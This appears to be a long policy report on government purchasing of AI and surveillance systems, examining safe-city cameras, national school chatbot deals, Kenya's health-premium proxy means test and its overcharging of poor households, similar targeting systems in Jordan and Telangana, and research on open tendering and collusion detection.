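Part of the system has already come up for renewal. In August 2026 Dev Sunassy, a member of the party Linion Moris, asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the contract for the central software and servers. According to Le Mauricien's *FCC*, he said that two firms had bid and that the authorities had chosen the offer that was about Rs 700 million more expensive. His source was an unnamed whistleblower, and a more expensive bid can win fairly on quality. The bid evaluation would help to show whether this one did.

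### Why governments buy, and whether crime falls

Governments have serious reasons to want these systems. A police force with too few officers to patrol every street can use a control room to watch many places at once. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) lists the availability of Chinese platforms, affordable finance, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats as drivers of adoption. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, a CSIS commentary, reports that Chinese prices are often 30 to 40 percent lower than those of competitors. Buying a single package also spares the ministry from coordinating separate contracts for cameras, cables and software.

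In June 2026, Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced a KSh25 billion (about $194 million) police project to bring facial recognition to six cities, starting with Nairobi. He said that linking it to national identity records would help police detect and investigate crime (Kamau, 2026, *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First*). The price is close to the inventory's total for Kenya.

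Speed is the weakest of these arguments, at least in Mauritius, where the system was still incomplete 18 months after its deadline. Cheap credit is a benefit, though the police in Mauritius pay a lease rather than the bank's rate. Cameras also help a short-staffed force less than claimed, because somebody still has to watch the screens and reach the scene.

The suppliers' strongest claim is that their systems reduce crime. Huawei said that crime fell by 46 percent between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin, CSIS, 2019), which identified 73 agreements in 52 countries, compared this claim with police data. The Kenyan police had recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi in 2015 and a rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed. The figures may cover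 different areas, and people may report more crime once they expect a response. Even so, a government should not rely on the 46 percent figure when deciding whether to sign a contract.

Comparing crime before and after cameras are installed gives only weak evidence of their effect. Police tend to put cameras where crime has recently been high, and crime often falls after an unusually bad year even without them. Offenders may also move a few streets away. A convincing study would compare similar places with and without cameras over the same period.

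Researchers have done many such studies of ordinary CCTV, mostly in Britain and the United States. Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 of them in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 percent more in places with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. A safe city system might reduce crime more because it can identify people, or less because fewer officers are available to respond.

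The 2026 inventory found "no compelling evidence" that the African systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. It also found that courts had made little use of the footage, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*. The inventory did not include a controlled comparison, so it could have missed a modest effect. The limited use in court is more telling, because police who regularly caught suspects on camera would be expected to use the recordings at trial. CSIS's later commentary also describes smart cities that fail to deliver what their suppliers promised. Hicks cites researchers who think some projects mainly provide a "security aesthetic", the look of a modern police force.

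A minister who wants that look, or wants to watch opponents, may be satisfied with a system that has no effect on crime. Crime figures would then not show whether the system did what the minister wanted. The 2026 researchers report that in Mozambique the cameras are in places where the political opposition is concentrated.

Kenya could still learn whether its new system works. Murkomen's plan begins in Nairobi and reaches the other cities later, so the police could install cameras in randomly chosen districts first and compare crime and arrests there with those in districts still waiting for cameras. That would cost little beyond record-keeping, provided the government published the order of installation and the method before the first cameras went up.

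### Chatbots for a whole country's schools

Governments have also begun to sign national agreements for language-model assistants. These assistants need no cameras or cables, so they can reach classrooms within months of a deal's announcement.

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the government of El Salvador announced that the company's assistant, Grok, would reach more than one million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. They also promised to jointly develop methods and datasets for using AI responsibly in classrooms. The announcement did not include a price, a tender, a trial in a few schools or an independent evaluation. An unpublished contract might cover some of these points, but parents and auditors could not judge the deal from the announcement alone.

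A trial would have been prudent, because five months earlier Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X after xAI changed its instructions. The ministry would need to test the system in Salvadoran Spanish, on the national curriculum and with the questions children actually ask, and repeat the test after each update.

Other governments have started smaller. In September 2025, Greece signed a memorandum with OpenAI for a pilot in 20 secondary schools. Estonia started that autumn with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils, after talks with more than one AI company. Both countries have more administrative capacity than most of the states in the surveillance inventory, but almost any education ministry could manage a pilot in 20 schools.

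Suppliers may offer such systems free or almost free. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies at $1 per agency for a year, and xAI followed in September with Grok at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. These prices look like the early bargains that the switching-cost model predicts, though the companies may also want publicity or experience. A good free assistant could benefit a poor state, particularly in schools that lack teachers.

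Many procurement rules apply only above a certain price, so they handle gifts badly. Suppose the law requires an open tender above $100,000, and a supplier offers its assistant free to one million pupils for two years. The deal needs no tender because its price is below the threshold. If the supplier then charges $1 a month for each pupil, the ministry will owe $12 million a year, or $36 million over the next three years, and its teachers will have built their lessons around the product. The ministry could avoid this by applying the threshold to the expected cost over five years, including the price after the free period.

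A Slovenian ministry invited bids for access to a legal database, and one firm offered it for €0. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a contract falls outside the EU's definition of a public contract if the ministry pays nothing and the supplier gets nothing else of clear value. But the ministry could not reject the bid for that reason alone, and first had to ask the firm to explain its price. An education ministry could likewise ask an AI company to explain an offer of €0. If the company said it wanted the pupils' conversations to improve its models, the ministry would be giving it data in exchange for the service, and could ask other companies what they would offer for that data.

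Inventories also miss free deals. The count of safe city systems relied on public accounts, which show no payment for a donated chatbot. Auditors who choose contracts by value would overlook such a deal too. A public register of every AI system in government use, whatever its price, would include these deals.

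## Outside tests of deployed algorithms: Kenya, Jordan and Telangana

A register would show which AI systems a government uses but not whether they work. Kenya's auditors and judges examined the purchase of the national health platform without testing the algorithm that estimates what informal workers should pay for insurance. Journalists tested it and published the results in May 2026, nineteen months after the insurance scheme began.

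Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarizes the newsroom's investigation with the Guardian and the Kenyan investigative outlet Africa Uncensored. The reporters rebuilt the model and compared its predictions with households' actual consumption.

### How Kenya estimates an income

Kenyan employers deduct 2.75 percent of gross pay for the insurance fund. Households in the informal economy, where 83 percent of workers are, also owe 2.75 percent of income, with a minimum of Sh300 a month. These workers have no payslips, so the Social Health Authority has to estimate what their households earn.

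It uses a proxy means test, a method that World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalize in the 1990s. Statisticians fit a formula to a detailed survey of what a sample of households own and consume, then apply it to families outside the survey. They usually predict consumption rather than income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings.

Kenya's version uses 43 variables, Lighthouse Reports found, ranging from the gender of the household head to whether the roof is tile or iron. It is a linear regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results:

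log(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is an answer, such as 1 for a household with a radio and 0 for one without, and each b is a weight. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the calculation. Urban and rural households have separate weights, so an extra room can count for more in one area than in the other.

The authority fitted the model to the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covered 17,000 households and used data from 2020. The government put a general formula into law in March 2024 but did not disclose the variables. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told the reporters that the formula might as well have been in ancient Egyptian, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that carried the full investigation.

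### Rebuilding the model from public data

In August 2025, Africa Uncensored asked the authority for the formula, variables and weights under Kenya's access-to-information law. The authority did not respond until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it sent a ten-page document with the formula and variables but not the weights.

The reporters got the survey from the national statistics bureau, so they could estimate the weights themselves. They separated urban from rural households and used 80 percent of each group to fit the model. They kept the other 20 percent for testing, since a model tends to look more accurate on the households used to build it. For each test household, they compared the prediction with the consumption recorded in the survey.

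The model's R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption it accounts for, was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. The model overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and got it right for 16 percent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) took the investigation to mean that the tool would overcharge 80 to 90 percent of people, but the 80 percent figure applies only to the poorest households.

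The reporters also measured exclusion errors, in which the model classifies a poor household as not poor. The model made this error for 39 percent of the poorest 40 percent of households. It did better than chance, since a lottery that picked 40 percent of households would miss 60 percent of the poor ones. When the target was the poorest quarter, the model missed more than half of them, while a lottery that picked a quarter of households would miss 75 percent.

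These results are typical of the method. The R-squared values are similar to those of comparable models elsewhere, and a report for Australia's aid agency found exclusion errors of 44 to 71 percent in four countries. Better programmers therefore probably would not have fixed Kenya's model.

The errors most affect poor families that share some trait with richer ones, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a prosperous county. One elderly farmer in Murang'a County said in the survey that he and his wife sometimes skipped meals. They had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had a year of vocational school. Under the model, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium.

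### Why regression overcharges the poor

Suppose two rural families have the same roof, toilet and radio, but one consumes far less because its main earner is ill. The questions don't cover the illness, so the model gives both families the same estimate, close to the average for homes like theirs. The model tends to overestimate the consumption of very poor families, who often have some misfortune that the questions miss, and to underestimate that of very rich families, who often have some unmeasured advantage.

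R-squared determines the size of the effect. Let y be a household's true log consumption, ŷ the prediction and μ the average. A least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the covariance of ŷ and y equals the variance of ŷ, which is R² times the variance of y. If both follow a bell curve, the average prediction for households with true value y is

E[ŷ | y] = μ + R² (y − μ).

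The prediction keeps only a fraction R² of the household's distance from the average. For a rural household, that is 46 percent.

If, for illustration, log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, a rural household one standard deviation below the mean consumes e^(−0.6), or 0.55, of the median. The model typically predicts e^(−0.46 × 0.6), or 0.76, of the median. Since the premium is a fixed share of predicted consumption, the household pays 38 percent too much (0.76 ÷ 0.55 = 1.38).

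| True consumption, relative to the median | Rural model (R² = 0.46): prediction | Error in the charge | Urban model (R² = 0.66): prediction | Error in the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (two standard deviations below) | 0.58 | +91% | 0.45 | +50% |
| 0.55 (one below) | 0.76 | +38% | 0.67 | +23% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.82 (one above) | 1.32 | −28% | 1.49 | −18% |
| 3.32 (two above) | 1.74 | −48% | 2.21 | −34% |

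Based on the rural figures, a family that lives on Sh20,000 a month and should pay Sh550 would get a bill of about Sh760. The Sh300 minimum applies to any household with an estimated income below about Sh10,900, so a family living on Sh5,000 would pay 6 percent of its income even if the algorithm predicted that income perfectly.

A more sophisticated model using the same 43 answers, such as a neural network, might raise R-squared somewhat, and the overcharge would shrink accordingly but not disappear. Any method that minimizes average squared error predicts toward the middle when its inputs leave much unexplained.

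The ministry could correct for the shrinkage by cutting every charge by 28 percent. The bill would then be right for the household at 0.55 of the median, but the median household would pay 28 percent too little. Alternatively, the ministry could spread the predictions out by dividing each one's distance from the average by R². Bills would then be right on average at every level of consumption, but individual errors would grow. In this illustration, about a third of rural households would get a bill that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.9 or more.

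### How far to trust the replication

The reporters did not have the authority's exact weights. The authority may also have cleaned the survey data, filled in missing values or adjusted the predictions afterward, in which case its premiums would differ from the reporters'. The reporters published their code, and academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the replication.

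Lighthouse Reports also noted that its R-squared values were close to those in an academic paper that built a model from the same survey and had an author who had worked on the authority's system. *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) fits that description. It reported an exclusion error of 25.9 percent for the poorest 40 percent of households, well below the reporters' 39 percent. The publisher withdrew the paper in May 2026 at the authors' request, so it is now weak support for either figure.

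Real applicants fill in the form themselves, so they may also behave differently from survey households. A family that leaves out its fridge could lower its premium and offset some of the overcharge. The authority told the reporters that it tries to prevent this by taking values from government databases. The model's age, however, would make its errors larger than the reporters measured. They tested it on households from the same survey that had produced it, so their results do not include any error from changes in prices and jobs since 2020.

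Part of the 80 percent may come from the survey itself. Some families look poorest only because they forgot to report things they had consumed, and for them the model's higher estimate may be closer to the truth. The survey also measured consumption, while the law bases charges on income. The overcharge may therefore be smaller than it appears, but it is unlikely to reverse, because any model that explains only half of the differences between households pulls its estimates toward the average and so overstates the poorest.

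### The warning before launch

The authority had received much of this advice before it launched the scheme. It had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model, and IDinsight delivered its final report at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. The consultants called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They found that the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty, and that it predated several economic shocks. Without new data, they wrote, the system was "highly likely" to miscalculate people's means.

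No newer national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed adjustments. One model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and others would then place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would override some results, for example by moving every household whose head was retired or not working to the Sh5,000–10,000 band. IDinsight estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7 percent, but it did not guarantee an overall improvement. It said it could not supply accuracy figures without current national data.

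The reporters tested these changes as well. The simpler regression had put 54 percent of low-income households in the correct band, and the adjusted version put 47 percent there. Both versions placed about half of these households in too high a band. The drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict IDinsight, because IDinsight had collected new data while the reporters used the 2021 survey.

It is unclear which version Kenya uses. IDinsight gave the code for its version to the health ministry and said that Safaricom and the authority's staff were responsible for deploying it. A year later, the authority told the reporters it was using the original regression. A family disputing its premium would therefore struggle to find out which model had produced it.

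The schedule left little time for a better test. World Health Expo's *Is proxy means testing ideal for Kenya's healthcare landscape?* had warned that the target of a working model by July 2024 was tight. One person with knowledge of the discussions told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned against relying on the predictions, and another said that health ministry officials had also resisted. These sources are anonymous, but IDinsight's warning is in a written report, and its date shows that the government had it before the launch.

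### Why the designers accepted the error

David Khaoya, a co-author of the withdrawn paper, helped develop the test while working for Palladium, a consultancy that the US aid agency USAID funded to advise the ministry. He told the reporters that the team knew the formula would misjudge both richer and poorer households and had to choose which mistakes to reduce. The government chose to assess richer households correctly, even if more poor households then paid too much.

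He reasoned that a rich family with a low bill would never report the mistake, whereas a poor family with a high bill would have a reason to appeal, and the authority could then correct the bill. If appeals were quick, cheap and fair, this would be a sensible way to find errors that the model cannot detect.

But poor families are the least able to use such a process. They do not know what income the model assigned them or which answers raised it. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor neighborhood of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason. Appeals also take time that a patient may not have. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living, broke her leg and learned at the hospital that she had to pay a year's premium, Sh7,800, before her operation. Friends raised less than half, and the hospital sent her home for a week.

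An engineer who worked on the model gave the reporters another possible motive, saying that as the revenue estimates came in, the government asked whether the model could have "a higher yield". If this single account is accurate, the government was treating the question of who pays too much as a question of revenue, which a supplier could settle by changing a parameter that outsiders would not see.

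### The authority's reply

The authority responded on 6 May 2026, two days after publication. According to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the authority argued that the old insurer had been harder on the poor, because a person earning Sh10,000 a month paid a flat Sh500, or 5 percent of income, while someone earning Sh1 million paid Sh1,700, or 0.17 percent. It also said that the state pays the premiums of the poorest households, that others can pay in instalments, and that anyone can ask for a review.

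The comparison with the old fee is fair in principle. At 2.75 percent with a minimum of Sh300, the person on Sh10,000 would now pay 3 percent of their income, provided the model estimates that income correctly. If it put the same person's income at Sh23,600, the premium would be Sh650, or 6.5 percent of their actual income, which is more than they paid before. A community health worker in Nairobi told the reporters that most of her clients are assigned a premium of Sh650.

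The authority also published the distribution of premiums, which assesses 45 percent of informal households at Sh300 to Sh500 a month and 47 percent at Sh501 to Sh850. It presented these figures as proof that the tool favors low earners, but they are not proof because they do not include households' true incomes. A model that overestimated low incomes and underestimated high ones would also give many households mid-range premiums. More than half of informal households are now assessed at more than the old flat fee of Sh500, though some of them can presumably afford it.

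People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) quotes the authority as saying that it designed the test to minimize errors in both directions, and that some of the questions the reporters highlighted do not affect current premiums. The authority did not publish error rates. People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026) reports the journalists' reply that the authority's statement neither refuted their findings nor answered the questions they had sent before publication. The authority could settle much of the dispute by releasing the weights and its own test results.

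The government was still using the test in November 2026. Official figures to the end of March show 12.6 million main members from the informal sector, 4.2 million from the formal sector and 4.78 million active contributors in total (allAfrica, *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?*, 2026). If nearly all the formal members were paying through their employers, only about 600,000 informal members, or one in 20, were paying.

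Overcharging explains at most part of that. According to the Institute of Public Finance (2025), a Kenyan think tank, both voluntary and compulsory schemes around the world have struggled to enroll informal workers, partly because many of these workers see little value in insurance. But overcharging gives poor families another reason not to pay.

### Whether another method would do better

The case for the proxy test is based largely on Kenya's earlier schemes that paid premiums for the poor. Maritim et al. (2026), in *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, interviewed 23 people involved in them. In a program that began in 2014, about 65 percent of beneficiaries came from the wealthiest groups. Another, from 2020, let counties draw up the lists of beneficiaries, and their methods varied widely. An official said this experience was one reason for choosing a statistical model,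 which would make the rules less subjective and the same everywhere.

Local lists also gave politicians an opening. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024), a brief from the same research, describes lists that rewarded supporters and electoral strongholds. That is a form of favoritism that a fixed formula does make harder. The brief compares four methods:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
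|---|---|---|
| Cover everyone, or everyone in a group such as the elderly | Misses nobody in the group | May not put the neediest first |
| Cover everyone in a poor area | Easy to run | Includes better-off residents |
| Ask local leaders who is poor | Uses local knowledge | Subjective, and open to capture by local elites |
| Proxy means test | Standardized | May exclude some of the poor |

Lighthouse Reports did not test any of the alternatives, so its results do not show that Kenya chose the worst one. Some studies have found that proxy tests identify poor households better than communities do. A flat fee needs no prediction but takes a larger share of poor households' income, and the Institute of Public Finance points out that charging poorer households a lower premium requires some assessment of means.

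Most of this argument concerns deciding who gets a subsidy, but Kenya also uses the test to bill millions of households. A family wrongly left off a subsidy list loses help it should have had, while a family billed too much may lose its insurance, and with it the operation it would have covered. The evidence for proxy tests is therefore weaker for billing than for allocating subsidies. The government could limit the harm by charging everyone in the informal sector the minimum unless it had direct evidence of a higher income, such as a vehicle registration or a business license, though it would collect less money.

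KEMRI-Wellcome suggests a standard electronic test whose results local people then verify. Local verification would catch cases like that of the farmer in Murang'a, but it could also bring back the old favoritism.

In July 2026, President Ruto announced that Kenya would fund all university students and drop the model that had based their support on predicted family means. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reported that a senator asked him to reconsider the health scheme too. Ruto said he dropped the model because it had nearly closed most universities, so his decision is not evidence about the accuracy of its predictions.

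### Jordan: a ranking financed by the World Bank

Jordan's Takaful program pays cash to poor families, with World Bank funding. *Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) examines how the National Aid Fund chooses them. The fund first removes families that fail certain rules, including any that own a car less than five years old. An algorithm then ranks the rest on 57 indicators of income and wellbeing, and the fund pays those ranked poorest until the budget runs out.

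Some indicators can mislead, as the radio did in Murang'a. A poor family in a badly insulated home with old appliances may use a lot of electricity, and a rural family may need an old car to fetch water. Human Rights Watch also described applicants who struggled to reconcile their reported income and spending on the form, and some who changed the figures so that the form would accept them.

The organization relied mainly on interviews with about 70 people and did not have the ranking's weights. Its report shows how the ranking can go wrong but, unlike the Kenyan replication, does not estimate how often it does. The World Bank defended targeting as a way to direct a limited budget to those who need it most. By the time of the report, Jordan had merged Takaful into a broader Unified Cash Transfer program that kept the algorithmic ranking.

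### Telangana: matching the wrong person

Samagra Vedika, a system used by the Indian state of Telangana, links records from many government databases to build a profile of each person instead of predicting income. Officials used it to find people whose cars or other property disqualified them from subsidized food. The Hyderabad company Posidex supplied the matching software.

The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, reported with Al Jazeera in 2024 that Telangana had canceled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications between 2014 and 2019. In one case, the state's algorithm mistook a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and the rickshaw puller's family lost its card.

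In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. By the time the journalists obtained the figures, officials had reviewed 205,734 cases and found that 15,471 of the families (7.5 percent) were eligible after all. The reviewed cases were not a random sample, so the rate for all 1.86 million cancellations could be higher or lower. The state also canceled cards for reasons unrelated to the software.

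The court's order came years after families had lost their food rations. Outsiders would have found the system harder to replicate than Kenya's, because the matching depends on private software and confidential records instead of a public survey. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika and reported in 2024 that it could not get the access it needed.

### Where a test would have stopped each purchase

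Kenya could have found the problem while writing the specification. A competent statistician could have split the existing survey 80/20 and run a regression in days. This would have shown the ministry that 43 questions about housing and possessions could not support a fair individual bill, before it put the formula into law or committed the platform to using it. Waiting for an acceptance test on the finished system would have cost more and left less time to choose another method.

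The best time to test Jordan's algorithm was before the World Bank and the government agreed on the indicators. They could have visited a random sample of applicants, measured their full consumption and compared it with the ranking. This would also have shown whether the car rule excluded families that were clearly poor. A lender can pay for such a test even when the borrower has no statisticians available.

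Telangana needed an acceptance test on its own records after delivery and before the first cancellation. Officials could have visited 1,000 randomly chosen households that the system had flagged. If 7.5 percent of the flags were wrong, they would have found about 75 mistakes and could have estimated the error rate to within two percentage points. Even a weak state usually has staff who can make such visits.

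A test alone does not stop a purchase, though. Kenya's government had IDinsight's findings and launched the system anyway. To have had any effect, the evaluation would have needed a limit set in advance, such as the largest share of poor households that the model could overcharge by a quarter or more, and a rule barring the authority from sending bills until the model met it. The government would also have had to publish the result, so that families and their lawyers could enforce the limit without waiting two years for journalists to rebuild the model.

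## Contract data: does open tendering help?

A failed test helps a ministry only if the ministry can turn to another supplier, and an open tender is the usual way to find one. Researchers use contract records and surveys to check whether open tendering brings lower prices, better work and less corruption. Most of this evidence concerns roads, building works and standard goods such as fuel and paper, and none of the studies below examines AI purchases separately.

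### Laws and practice in 187 countries

Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022), in *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials in 187 countries how their governments would buy one imaginary job, resurfacing 20 kilometers of two-lane road for $2.5 million. They used the answers about written rules to build a law index from 0 to 4, with up to one point for each of four themes: publishing documents, opening the competition, limiting officials' power to exclude bidders, and controlling changes to the contract. A high score means officials have little freedom.

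A practice index measures what officials actually do. For example, respondents reported whether the law requires officials to publish tender notices, and whether officials publish them more than half the time. Rwanda has the highest law score (3.35) and Estonia the highest practice score (3.38).

The same respondents rated the outcomes for integrity (bribes, favoritism, collusion and avoidance of competition) and quality (delays, cost overruns and poor work). The study used education levels as a proxy for state capacity.

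Strict procurement practice correlated with good outcomes (0.55 for integrity and 0.53 for quality), but strict laws did not (−0.18 and −0.07). The same people rated both practice and outcomes, which may explain part of the correlation. When road ratings came from a separate business survey, the correlation between practice and road quality was 0.14.

When the researchers split the countries by education, stricter laws went with better quality in the less educated half, but in the more educated half quality if anything fell as laws became stricter. The pattern for integrity was similar, though the improvement in the less educated half was weak. In an earlier version of the study, which the researchers summarized on the economics website VoxEU, the association between stricter laws and corruption was −0.13 in low-capacity countries and −0.06 in high-capacity ones, so laws seemed to reduce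 corruption about twice as much where capacity was low.

The difference between the two halves is statistically weak. Its t-statistic was −1.82 for integrity and −1.44 for quality, short of the usual threshold of about 1.96 in either direction. The result was stronger when Bosio and colleagues let the effect of laws vary gradually with education instead of splitting the countries in two. It then held for collusion, favoritism, delays, overruns and poor work, but not for bribes or the avoidance of competition.

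Countries choose their own laws, so a reforming government might pass strict procurement rules while also reducing corruption by other means. A comparison of countries can therefore confuse the effect of the rules with the effect of the other reforms. A sudden rule change, such as the World Bank's 2003 procurement reform, or an experiment, such as one in Punjab that gave some officials more freedom, can separate these effects better.

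Officials may not follow a law after it passes. The less educated half of countries averaged 2.21 for law and 1.90 for practice, while the more educated half averaged 1.98 and 2.32. Among countries with similar incomes, one extra point for law was associated with only 0.27 extra points for practice.

*Public Procurement Regulation and Road Quality* (Djankov, Ghossein and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of 142 economies, seems to conflict with the finding that laws alone don't predict outcomes. It found that economies with better procurement rules tended to have better roads, especially outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. But its score for those rules also rewarded online access to documents and prompt payment of suppliers, which restrict officials very little. A weak state could adopt rules on access and payment for its AI purchases with little loss of discretion.

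Both surveys assume an open tender for road works. They compare stricter and looser versions of open tendering, so they cannot show what a government loses by making a direct award.

### Why a rule can help one state and hurt another

Bosio and colleagues explain their result with a model of two bidders, an insider and an outsider. The insider can bribe the official but the outsider cannot, perhaps because foreign bribery laws apply to it. The bidders and the official all know how good each product is, but nobody can prove it in court. Under a strict rule, the official must admit both bidders and accept the lower bid. An official with discretion may exclude a bidder for supposedly poor quality.

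Suppose it costs a local firm $4 million to supply a claims system and a foreign firm $5 million. The foreign system is worth $2 million more to the public, and the ministry will pay at most $6 million. In the model's auction, the lower bidder wins and receives the price its rival bid. If only one firm remains, it receives the $6 million maximum.

| Arrangement | Winner | Price | Public gain compared with the strict rule |
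|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Local firm | $5m | 0 |
| Discretion, official excludes the weaker product | Foreign firm | $6m | +$1m |
| Discretion, official takes a bribe | Local firm | $6m | −$1m |

Two numbers determine whether the official takes the bribe. One is α, the value the official places on a dollar of public benefit compared with a dollar of bribe. The other is θ, the amount a firm must spend to give the official a bribe worth one dollar, which rises with the risk of detection. Choosing the local system at $6 million instead of the foreign one costs the public $2 million, so the official will want a bribe of at least $2 million × α. The local firm would make a profit of $2 million, so it can offer a bribe worth at most $2 million ÷ θ. They can make a deal if

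αθ < 1.

Both numbers are likely to be higher in a capable state. The same freedom therefore leaves the public $1 million better off in one country and $1 million worse off in another.

The strict rule has another drawback if firms can adjust their products. A local firm that knows the lowest bid must win can use cheaper materials to undercut its rival, and the official has to accept the result. An official who is free to exclude bad products, and who wants to, would deter the firm from doing this.

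The model assumes that officials can judge quality. If they cannot, an honest ministry gains nothing from discretion, because it cannot tell which bidder to exclude. This strengthens the case for strict rules when a weak state buys AI. But the model also assumes, as Laffont and Tirole do, that even the worse product is worth buying, which may not be true of AI.

### What European prices add

The survey had no data on actual contract prices. Hoekman and Tas (2022), in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, compared the survey's law and practice scores with 208,346 contracts that 33 European countries awarded in 2019. They included only smaller contracts, for which each country sets its own rules, and took account of the type of purchase, the type of buyer and the estimated cost.

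Stricter laws had no clear relationship with prices. Stricter practice was associated with higher prices, particularly where government was more effective, as the model predicts. Open procedures were associated with lower prices overall, but the estimated reduction was about eight times larger in the more effective states. In the less effective states, the reduction could have been due to chance.

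These findings are a reason not to expect large savings from open tendering in a weak state. However, the less effective governments in this sample are European and probably more capable than many now buying AI. A low price also doesn't prove that a purchase was good, and these data do not include quality.

Foreign firms and small and medium-sized firms also won more contracts where practice was stricter, and both links were strongest in the less effective states. A small country with no AI suppliers of its own might value that more than a lower price.

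### Red flags and what they miss

Contract records don't show bribes, so researchers look for signs that officials have restricted competition. *Corruption manual for beginners* (Fazekas, Toth and King, 2013) develops 30 such indicators from 20 corruption techniques and tests them on Hungarian contracts from 2009 to 2012. *Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (2017) applies two measures to 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries: single bidding in markets with enough suppliers to compete, and a score that combines several red flags.

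A flag might be a very short deadline or a tender that officials never advertised. To check whether a flag is useful, researchers can test whether flagged tenders more often draw only one bidder. If tenders with short deadlines draw as many bidders as others, the deadline probably isn't keeping anyone out. Researchers can also test whether flagged contracts cost more, as Abdou, Basdevant and colleagues (2022) did in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. They caution that prices can also differ because a market has few suppliers, as the markets for many AI products do.

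Bid counts can overstate competition because officials may disqualify bidders after they submit. Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016), in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision*, examined a random sample of 188 road contracts in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Of these, 155 received only one bid. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified all but one bidder. A database that records only the number of bids would count those 24 as competitive, although officials compared no prices.

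Firms can also create false competition themselves. *How to Find Conspiracy in ProZorro*, a guide from Transparency International Ukraine, describes firms that registered a second company because an open tender needed at least two bidders. ProZorro is the online procurement system that Ukraine's public bodies have had to use since August 2016. A minimum-bidder rule can therefore lead a firm that would have bid honestly on its own to add a sham competitor. Similarly, Fazekas and colleagues concluded that many new rules in Hungary had changed the form of corruption but not its total amount.

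*Detection of Collusive Networks in Multistage Auctions* (Baránek, Musolff and Titl, 2025) presents a way to detect sham competitors from their bids. In these auctions, firms make an opening bid and can then lower it. Two firms with similar opening bids probably have similar costs, so each has good reason to undercut the other. The method looks for pairs of firms that compete with other firms but not with each other.

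One study in Ukraine identified 1,857 collusive firms, which took part in 15.57 percent of auctions and raised costs by 1.95 percent. The method seems to find real cartels, because Ukraine's competition authority was about nine times more likely to sanction the pairs of firms it picked out. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (Wachs and Kertész, 2019) instead looked for close-knit groups of firms that often bid in the same tenders, and tested this approach on nearly 150,000 contracts in Georgia.

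Neither method would help much with a national claims engine. Both need the same firms to appear together in many tenders, and a country may buy only one such system in ten years. Officials would instead have to check who owns each bidder and whose model it uses. Two local resellers with different owners might both offer the same foreign company's model, leaving the ministry with two bids but only one product.

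### Moving tenders online in India and Indonesia

Lewis-Faupel and colleagues also studied what happened when governments moved open tenders online. With paper tenders, an official can refuse to hand over the documents or lose a rival's bid, and local firms can threaten outsiders who come to submit bids. An online system makes all of this harder.

The study's Indian data come from a national rural roads program. Nine of the 27 states and territories in the study adopted online tendering between 2004 and 2009. In Indonesia, the public works ministry introduced its system in Jakarta in 2004 and extended it to the provinces over the next five years, although firms still had to submit final bids on paper. The study compared changes in results in places that had adopted these systems with changes over the same period in places that had not. This controls for permanent differences between regions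 and for changes that affected the whole country.

| Change after online tendering | Indian roads | Indonesian works | Indonesian consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | +2% (not significant) | −5% (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |
| Projects finishing late | No change | −16 points | +35 points (not significant) |
| Completed roads rated satisfactory at first inspection | +12 points | No data | No data |
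| Winner from the same district or province | −11 points | −4 points (not significant) | −23 points |

The road ratings are the most convincing result. Retired engineers from other states inspected randomly chosen roads, so local officials could not easily influence the grades. The effect appeared only in completed roads, which made up 1,783 of the 11,350 first inspections. The evidence on delays is weaker, because the Indonesian result is significant only at the 10 percent level and the researchers found no improvement in India.

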